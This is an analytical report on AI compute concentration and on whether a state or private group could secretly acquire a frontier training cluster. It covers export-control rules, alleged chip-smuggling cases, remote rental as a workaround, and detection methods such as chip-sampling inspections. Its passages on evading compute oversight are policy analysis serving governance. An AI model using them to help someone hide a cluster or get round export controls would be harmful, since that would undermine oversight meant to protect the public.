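| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
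| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own sites |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million were in operation at the time, assuming chips take three months to install, so the five used about 38%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and their share was 51%.

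OpenAI probably used slightly more computing power than DeepMind, although Google owned about five million H100-equivalents and OpenAI owned very few. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and it uses some of the rest for advertising and content recommendations. A company that owns many chips may therefore have less computing power available for its own frontier models than one that rents many.

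Companies can also gain the use of chips without buying them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The first site alone equals almost half the compute SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. The rental doesn't change Epoch AI's ownership count, but a competitor now decides which models run on those chips.

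A tenant's control lasts only as long as its contract, and some arrangements give the developer less control than a tenant. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't operate the machines. Counting those machines would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

Both labs are starting to move towards owning their compute. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), the economics writer Matthew Klein sees a broader shift in which labs are "becoming hyperscalers".

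### Who is spending the money

According to a Goldman Sachs projection in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the five American companies that own the most compute will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together. The American total would pay for 16 one-gigawatt sites at Bernstein's cost of $47.3 billion each, but the companies won't build that many because some of the money goes to other things. Amazon, for instance, spends a large minority of its capital budget on warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

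Nvidia's revenue shows who is buying its chips now. Tom's Hardware gives the split for the quarter that ended in October 2026:

| Customers | Revenue | Growth in a year | Growth in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | 71% | 23% |
| AI clouds, industry and enterprises | $47.5 billion | 195% | 18% |

Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of the total. The growth rates imply a share of 69% a year earlier, so Nvidia's sales have become much less concentrated. The exact drop is uncertain because Nvidia reported a hyperscaler share of only slightly over 50% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, and it has probably changed which companies it counts as hyperscalers. Sales to hyperscalers also grew faster than sales to other customers in the latest quarter.

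Nvidia's figures understate the hyperscalers' share of new computing power because they exclude Google's and Amazon's custom chips. They also give little information about who uses the chips. CoreWeave, for example, rents machines to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Microsoft also rents from such companies and provides some of the capacity to its own customers. Much of the 195% growth may therefore serve the same few developers and hyperscalers.

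### How much of the concentration cost explains

High costs rule out most companies. The hyperscalers leading the expansion now put most of their operating profits into capital spending, so a company with much smaller profits can't match them from its own income. But cost alone doesn't explain why these five hold 71%. The largest sovereign wealth funds could also pay for several gigawatt sites, yet Epoch AI names none of them as owners.

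Economies of scale are one possible explanation. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies with substantial barriers to entry, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of the global cloud market. They don't estimate how much cheaper computing becomes as a cloud company grows. A simple formula shows what such an estimate would involve:

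$$\text{cost per useful chip-year} = \frac{c + F/N}{u}$$

Here $c$ is the yearly cost of one chip and its share of the site, $F$ is the yearly fixed cost of staff and software, $N$ is the number of chips, and $u$ is the share of time they are busy. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of Blackwell hardware gives a $c$ of about $16,000. Suppose $F$ is $1 billion.

| Chips owned | Cost if always busy | Cost if busy half the time |
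|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $36,000 | $72,000 |
| 500,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| 5 million | $16,000 | $33,000 |

Growing from 50,000 chips to 500,000 halves the average cost per chip, but growing tenfold again saves only about 10%. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for 16 owners with 500,000 Blackwell GPUs each, so scale economies of this size can't explain why five companies own most of them. If the fixed cost were $5 billion, the second tenfold increase would save about a third, which would favour the largest firms much more. The true fixed cost is uncertain, so these estimates are only a guide to what matters.

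In this example, keeping chips busy matters as much as a tenfold difference in size. Google and Meta can use their chips to rank advertisements and posts, and Google can also rent them to cloud customers. A new owner that only wants to train a model has to find other work for the chips between runs or pay for idle time. Google and Meta's advantage comes from revenue they already had, so a newcomer can't get it just by buying hardware.

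Scarcity also favours established buyers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that some customers were offering twice the regular price in 2026 to secure supply. The institute had a reason to stress the shortage, because it was arguing that chips made for China take capacity from American buyers. But if customers who offer double still have to compete, ordering early probably matters as well as money.

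Oracle's rise suggests that access to power and buildings can make up for a late start. Its capital spending rose from about $7 billion in 2023 to roughly $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. From late 2023 to January 2025 it leased more than two gigawatts of American data-centre capacity, more than any other company, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI. Because it leased the buildings, it could spend the vast majority of its capital budget on computers, and it had OpenAI as a customer for them.

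Differences in staff do more to explain which companies can turn chips into frontier models than which companies own the chips. Epoch AI judges that Microsoft and Amazon, despite owning enormous amounts of hardware, have much less advanced labs of their own than Google and Meta. Meta offered researchers very large pay packages in 2025 even though it already owned more computing power than OpenAI rented.

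The evidence supports a weaker claim, that cost limits the field to organisations that can raise tens of billions of dollars. Among those, existing customers, early orders and access to electricity seem to decide who gets the chips. xAI built Colossus within a few years of its founding, which shows that a newcomer can still enter. But it is one case, and SpaceX now rents much of Colossus's capacity to others.

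### How outside finance changes who can build

A company can secure frontier compute without tens of billions of dollars of its own if someone else guarantees its payments. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is providing $105 billion of credit support for the PORTS-Pike data-centre campus in Ohio, which will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. That sum is the most Nvidia could have to pay, not money it has spent. It is more than twice Bernstein's estimate for a one-gigawatt site.

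Lenders to a project like this normally expect to be repaid from the tenant's rent. They may doubt that a young AI company can keep paying for 20 years, especially when the chips will be obsolete much sooner. If Nvidia promises to cover a shortfall, the lenders can rely on Nvidia's finances as well. Nvidia made $77.5 billion of operating profit in one quarter, so $105 billion is about four months of profit at that rate.

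A guarantee can also make borrowing cheaper. By the repayment formula used for Epoch AI's site costs, a $47.3 billion site repaid over six years costs $9.6 billion a year at 6% interest and $11.5 billion at 12%, to take two illustrative rates. This suggests that expensive borrowing would put a newcomer at a 20% disadvantage, which is serious but smaller than the disadvantage of leaving half its chips idle. A guarantee helps most when a newcomer otherwise couldn't borrow at all, which would be a much bigger problem than a high interest rate.

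Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies. It sells them hardware and receives part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Some of the growth among Nvidia's smaller customers may therefore depend on its support.

This kind of finance lets more companies build, but it also gives Nvidia, the main chip supplier, a say in which ones. It is also risky for Nvidia, which could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time if demand for AI fell.

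Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's expansion, that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. That may be true of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but a developer with little revenue may not be able to borrow on similar terms.

### Whether others can catch up

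The clearest way to avoid the cost of owning compute is to rent it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did to reach the frontier. Renting spreads the cost over time, but the bills are still enormous. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Hourly GPU rents had risen by about 30% by May, and Epoch AI thinks demand from these two labs is the most likely cause.

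Governments are paying for more computing as well. The number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to a Center for a New American Security estimate cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, though this count doesn't measure the projects' size. GZERO Media also cites an estimate that Europe would need close to $600 billion over ten years to become self-sufficient in cloud computing and AI. The five American companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public machines 1.9-fold, which widens the gap about eightfold over six years.

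The cost of matching an older model keeps falling as chips improve. Developers can also narrow the gap with a better model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress analysis in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months, which distillation by Chinese labs cuts roughly in half. If this is right, a very unequal distribution of chips produces a fairly small difference in what the models can do.

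But a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep spending more. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a buyer has to increase its spending by about 68% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49) just to keep its share of new capacity. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown at nearly the same rate, 70% a year. An owner that stops buying falls behind quickly, because the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). At that rate, a cluster with 1% of the total would have 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two.

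OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's computing power. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects them to control most usable AI computing power by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He assumes that each new chip generation does three to five times as much work per watt as the last. Performance per watt in leading supercomputers grew only 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold in two years, so the change may come later than he expects.

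The two labs' computing capacity can't keep growing faster than the rest of the world's for long. Once they use most of the available chips, they can quadruple their capacity each year only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off, the frontier would move more slowly, and cheaper chips would give smaller developers a better chance of catching up.

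## Court records and scenario models: can a cluster be acquired in secret?

American prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China illegally. If they are right, the hardware's price and bulk did not prevent the purchases. But training a frontier model also requires powering, cooling and connecting thousands of GPUs, which is much harder to hide than a delivery.

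### Which chips need a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the country's export controls on chips. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so its TPP is about 40,000.

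Whether a seller needs a licence depends on where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and who will use the chips remotely. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026. A "restricted company" is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

| Destination or use | Licence | How BIS reviews applications |
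|---|---|---|
| Users in China or Macau, chips up to about the level of the H200 | Required | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Users in China or Macau, faster chips such as the B200 | Required | Presumption of denial |
| Restricted companies operating in other countries | Required | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, except for qualifying American-owned recipients | Case by case |
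| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for approved recipients | – |
| Data centres anywhere that give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP | Required | Case by case |

The first row dates from January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter may ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to American users, and must certify that the sales won't delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export.

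A Chinese company can't avoid these limits by buying through a foreign subsidiary. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to restricted companies in every country outside the United States. The subsidiary faces a stricter policy than its parent, because BIS presumes denial even for an H200 that the parent might obtain at home.

The requirement for the five countries took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a measure on remote access to chips, but the country requirements appear only in the rule's text, not in the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule, lists the five countries and cites diversion risks as the reason. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* gives the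 same list. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators.

Because of the exception for American-owned recipients, this part of the rule does not require a licence for an American cloud company to equip its own data centre in Malaysia, if the exporter files the required reports. A different exception covers the Emirates, where the department approved the government and certain companies in July 2026 to receive AI chips without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the November requirement as covering everyone else there. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

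### Cases in court

The largest known case involves people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office and Sun was a contractor, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors haven't charged the company.

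Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang is a fugitive (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Neither Liaw nor Chang has been tried.

The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* gives $2.5 billion as the total value of the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought. News reports often give it as the value of the servers that reached China, but prosecutors give a figure for the diversion over only one short period. They allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

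The FBI's investigation of Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, led to a second large case in October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment, and an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. These are allegations too. The case also provides a rare price record, $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers, or about $35,000 per GPU if each server held eight.

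Both American cases involve alleged false declarations about who would receive the servers. Prosecutors in Taiwan have brought indictments over servers with B300s, which are newer than any chip reportedly named in the Super Micro indictment.

BIS can also act without a trial. On 23 November 2026 it put the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods and will probably not get one. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026). Alibaba, which owns one of the six, says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing.

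### How many GPUs the money would buy

With $2.5 billion, a buyer could get about 33,000 GPUs in B200 servers, at $75,000 per GPU, or about 71,000 in H100 servers, at $35,000 per GPU. The B200s would do slightly more work, since 33,000 of them are equivalent to about 83,000 H100s.

$2.5 billion buys between 49% and 57% of the 145,000 H100s in the worked example of a 100-day training run. With 71,000 H100s, the low end of that range, the same run would take about 204 days. A buyer who could wait a few more months could therefore complete it, if all the servers reached one site and worked together.

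Diverted chips probably don't end up in a single cluster, because the servers go to many buyers. Training speed depends on the links between chips, so 71,000 GPUs in 70 places can't do the work of one cluster. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, which would equal 6,800 B200s or about 14,500 H100s. Even if one buyer received all of them, the training run would take about 850 days on the B200s or 1,000 on the H100s.

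These conversions use prices from a seller's list and a court exhibit. A smuggler probably charges more, so a Chinese buyer with $2.5 billion to spend would get fewer chips.

### Estimates of total diversion

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that little of this trade can be observed.

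Epoch AI starts from documented diversion and allows for undetected smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because this estimate covers several years and measures computing power rather than the number of chips, both it and the estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 can be right. If those 140,000 chips were all roughly as fast as an H100, the remaining 520,000 H100-equivalents would equal about 208,000 Blackwell GPUs, or a larger number of older GPUs smuggled in 2023 and 2025.

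Epoch AI's central estimate of diverted chips is about 4.5 times the size of the cluster in the worked example, and even the low end is twice its size. On these figures, enough chips have been diverted for a Chinese developer to assemble such a cluster, but it would have to gather a large share of them in one place, and other buyers presumably want them too.

### Why court cases reveal little about the total

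Even if all $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case reached China, they would account for only 11–13% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The $510 million accounts for 2–3%.

A case reaches court only after investigators have found a scheme, gathered evidence and identified someone to charge, which takes years. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before the indictment became public. Other export cases have taken longer. Applied Materials shipped chipmaking equipment to China illegally in 2021 and 2022 and settled with BIS in February 2026. The design-software firm Cadence paid a penalty in July 2025 for violations that began in 2015. Schemes from 2025 and 2026 may therefore be missing from the court record only because they are recent.

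Court figures can also be too high. An indictment may count everything a suspect company bought, including servers it used lawfully, and a jury may reject some of the allegations.

Seizures are an even worse guide. If $S$ is the value that authorities seize, $T$ the value that smugglers ship and $d$ the share that authorities catch, then

$$S = dT$$

Seizures of $500 million could be 5% of a $10 billion trade or 25% of a $2 billion trade. If seizures double the next year, smuggling may have doubled, or customs officers may have checked twice as many shipments. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate estimate of the share seized, $d$, such as one from random inspections.

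### Nvidia's argument from size

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed to the weight of a Grace Blackwell system, which he put at nearly two tons. Nvidia has also argued that building a data centre from smuggled parts is a poor investment, because data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products.

The weight argument applies to racks, but the American cases involve servers. The Indian Express reports that the Super Micro indictment names the H100, H200 and B200, all of which Nvidia's customers can buy in eight-GPU machines. The cases therefore don't show that anyone has diverted a 72-GPU rack, though they suggest that a buyer who wants tens of thousands of GPUs doesn't need one.

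The size of the shipments doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle either. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers moved in roughly three weeks. At the two server prices, that is 850 B200 servers or about 1,800 H100 servers. Although this is a lot for a criminal scheme, it is hard to spot because ordinary orders are so large. In the same month, each of the largest cloud companies was installing about 72,000 GPUs a week. The full $2.5 billion was less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue over those two years.

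Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion looks worse in hindsight, because the alleged shipments, worth half a billion dollars, ended in the month he made it. He may not have known about them, but a supplier can miss diversion that is taking place.

The argument about support is stronger, since large clusters break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 145,000 H100s would stop about every 21 minutes. An owner needs engineers who can find the faulty part, replace it and restart the run from a saved copy.

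Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused roughly half of Meta's interruptions. If every one of those faults destroyed a GPU, the cluster would lose 8% or 9% of its GPUs a year. The real loss is probably smaller, because a restart fixes many faults. An owner without a warranty could buy spares to replace the failed GPUs. The spares would cost much less than the hardware's depreciation, which is 17–25% of its value each year if it lasts four to six years. Lack of support makes a diverted cluster more expensive and less reliable, but the chips are still usable.

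The purchases in the Super Micro case allegedly continued for two years, which also suggests that the buyers could get the servers to work, because they would probably have stopped ordering otherwise. Even a badly maintained collection of servers has some use, since running a language model for users needs far less coordination between machines than training does.

### What it takes to run the chips

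The servers in the worked example cost $5.1 billion, out of about $8 billion for the whole site. The rest pays for the building, power, cooling and network, much of which is visible from outside.

The table shows how the task changes with size. It uses the H100 server price and the worked example's assumptions about power and utilisation.

| H100s | Cost of servers | Rated power of the computing equipment | Time for the worked training run |
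|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $560,000 | 23 kW | 2,500 years |
| 750 | $26 million | 1.1 MW | 53 years |
| 14,500 | $510 million | 21 MW | 2.7 years |
| 71,000 | $2.5 billion | 103 MW | 204 days |
| 145,000 | $5.1 billion | 210 MW | 100 days |

A cluster of 750 GPUs draws about as much power as a large office building or a small factory, so its electricity use would not attract attention. A 210-megawatt cluster needs a high-voltage connection and cooling towers like those at Google's building in Omaha.

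The largest cluster in the table is also no longer at the frontier. Colossus 2 has ten times as much computing capacity, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and nearly a gigawatt of IT power. To keep up with the leading developers, a secret project would have to hide a cluster that size and keep expanding it, because the world's total computing capacity has been growing more than threefold a year.

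Newer chips make a cluster somewhat easier to hide. The $2.5 billion would buy 33,000 B200s, which would need about 63 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. The H100s would need 103 megawatts and provide less computing power. But frontier developers get the same improvement, so the secret project's position relative to them doesn't change.

### Finding a cluster by inspection

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a system for checking compliance with limits on computing power. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to prove that each snapshot came from a training run that the rules allow.

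Simple probability shows how many chips they would need to check. If a share $f$ of all chips works on a forbidden run, the number of random inspections that gives a probability $P$ of finding at least one of those chips is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It treats them all as H100s and assumes that inspecting a chip used in the run always reveals the run.

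| Size of the forbidden run | Share of all chips | Inspections for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million H100s | 7.5% | 30 |
| 145,000 H100s | 0.7% | 320 |
| 14,500 H100s | 0.07% | 3,200 |
| 750 H100s | 0.004% | 61,000 |

Inspecting a sample of chips would easily catch a frontier training run but is very unlikely to catch a small one. Its weakness is that it assumes inspectors can draw the sample from every chip. Shavit's proposal relies on a register of who owns each chip, but inspectors can't sample smuggled chips if they don't know where they are. By Epoch AI's estimate, the register would start out missing 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the 145,000-GPU run several times over.

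This gap should matter less over time if regulators can keep track of new chips. The missing chips were about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. If capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, they will be about 1% of the total a year later, and some of them will have broken down.

Stricter limits are harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that total, so clusters below the limit aren't much of a threat to the ban. But a cluster ten times as large would need only six months, and its computing equipment would draw less than a quarter of a megawatt. Satellites and electricity records are of little help in finding a cluster that small. Inspectors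 would have to rely on knowing where the chips went, and the smuggling estimates cast doubt on whether they could.

### Finding a cluster through people and over time

A secret project also needs engineers, builders, electricians and managers. Suppose that $N$ people know about it and that each has an independent chance $p$ of exposing it in a given year. The chance that somebody does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

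If each of 1,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the project in a given year, the project has a 63% chance of exposure that year. If each person's chance is one in ten thousand, the figure falls to about 10%. These individual chances are illustrative. The real one depends on pay, loyalty, fear and how much each worker understands, so no single estimate should carry much weight.

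A project doesn't have to stay secret forever. It only has to finish before anyone stops it. If investigators are equally likely to discover it in any month, and take $M$ months on average, the chance of finishing a project of $T$ months undetected is

$$e^{-T/M}$$

| Average time to detection | Project takes 12 months | Project takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 2% |
| 29 months | 66% | 44% |

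The 29-month figure comes from the Super Micro case and is only a rough guide. Investigators must have known about the scheme some time before the indictment, and a building full of machines gives them more to find than a series of shipments does. Still, the table shows why a long delay is a problem for anyone who relies on prosecutions, since a developer could install the chips, finish a 100-day training run and copy the model elsewhere before a court heard the case.

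### A state and a private group

A government has large advantages in hiding a cluster. It can keep the site out of public permit records, restrict access to the area and give the builders security clearances. It may also control the power company. The whole facility for a 210-megawatt cluster needs nearly 300 megawatts, which is less than 0.03% of China's average electricity consumption of more than 1,000 gigawatts.

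A state with its own chip industry doesn't have to smuggle all its hardware. Chinese companies can use domestic accelerators, their stock of imported memory and any H200s that BIS licenses. Foreign intelligence services are probably the main threat to the secrecy of such a project, and outsiders have no good way to judge how often they succeed.

A state can also hide what a cluster is doing rather than the building itself. A satellite image shows a data centre's cooling towers but not whether the machines inside are serving chatbots or training a military model. Shavit's system of snapshots addresses this problem only if the state lets inspectors in.

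A private group has none of these powers. To build a 210-megawatt site, it would have to deal with a power company, a planning authority, a bank and several equipment makers, any of which might ask what the site was for. It would also need about $8 billion and a supply of scarce chips. Nvidia would almost certainly know about a $5 billion customer unless intermediaries placed the orders. A private company could keep its training plans confidential, as AI developers routinely do, but hiding the cluster itself from a government that was looking for it seems nearly infeasible.

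A private group can acquire a 750-GPU cluster almost as easily as a state can. A company or a rich individual can afford the $26 million, and an ordinary industrial building can supply the power. Cost and bulk therefore don't prevent secret acquisition at this scale, although a cluster this small is thousands of times slower than Colossus 2, the largest cluster by computing power.

### Renting as a substitute

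A developer who can rent chips doesn't need to hide a purchase. For a company with no Chinese or other restricted ownership, renting is lawful and widely available. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training run in the worked example would cost nearly $700 million, and the developer wouldn't have to arrange a building, imports or a repair team. Renting hides the project from satellites and customs officers, but the cloud provider knows who is paying and would find an order for 145,000 GPUs hard to overlook.

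Chinese companies used this route in the mid-2020s. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for AI chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The practice appeared lawful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

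BIS now takes a different view, arguing in the November 2026 rule that its existing controls had always applied if a restricted company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests the bureau wasn't sure it already had that authority.

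The new rule applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the operator reports them.

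The limit would rule out a frontier training run but not all serious work. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which 750 GPUs could provide in about five months. The same GPUs would need 53 years for the run in the worked example. A data centre that stays below the limit could still be breaking the older rule, at least as BIS reads it, if it mainly serves one restricted company.

Enforcement depends on data centres checking who their customers are. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter must get information about these checks from a foreign data centre, and BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't provide it. The rule also covers a customer outside China who trains models for a Chinese company. Such arrangements may be harder to check for than server ownership, because the customer's contracts with others are private.

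Closing the rental market could also increase smuggling. Many people allegedly diverted chips to China when they could apparently have sold computing time there lawfully, and the National Law Review asks why. One reason may be that some buyers wanted to control their own machines. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented capacity in 2027, they will have more reason to seek diverted chips, unless BIS licenses enough H200s or Chinese factories make enough chips to replace it.
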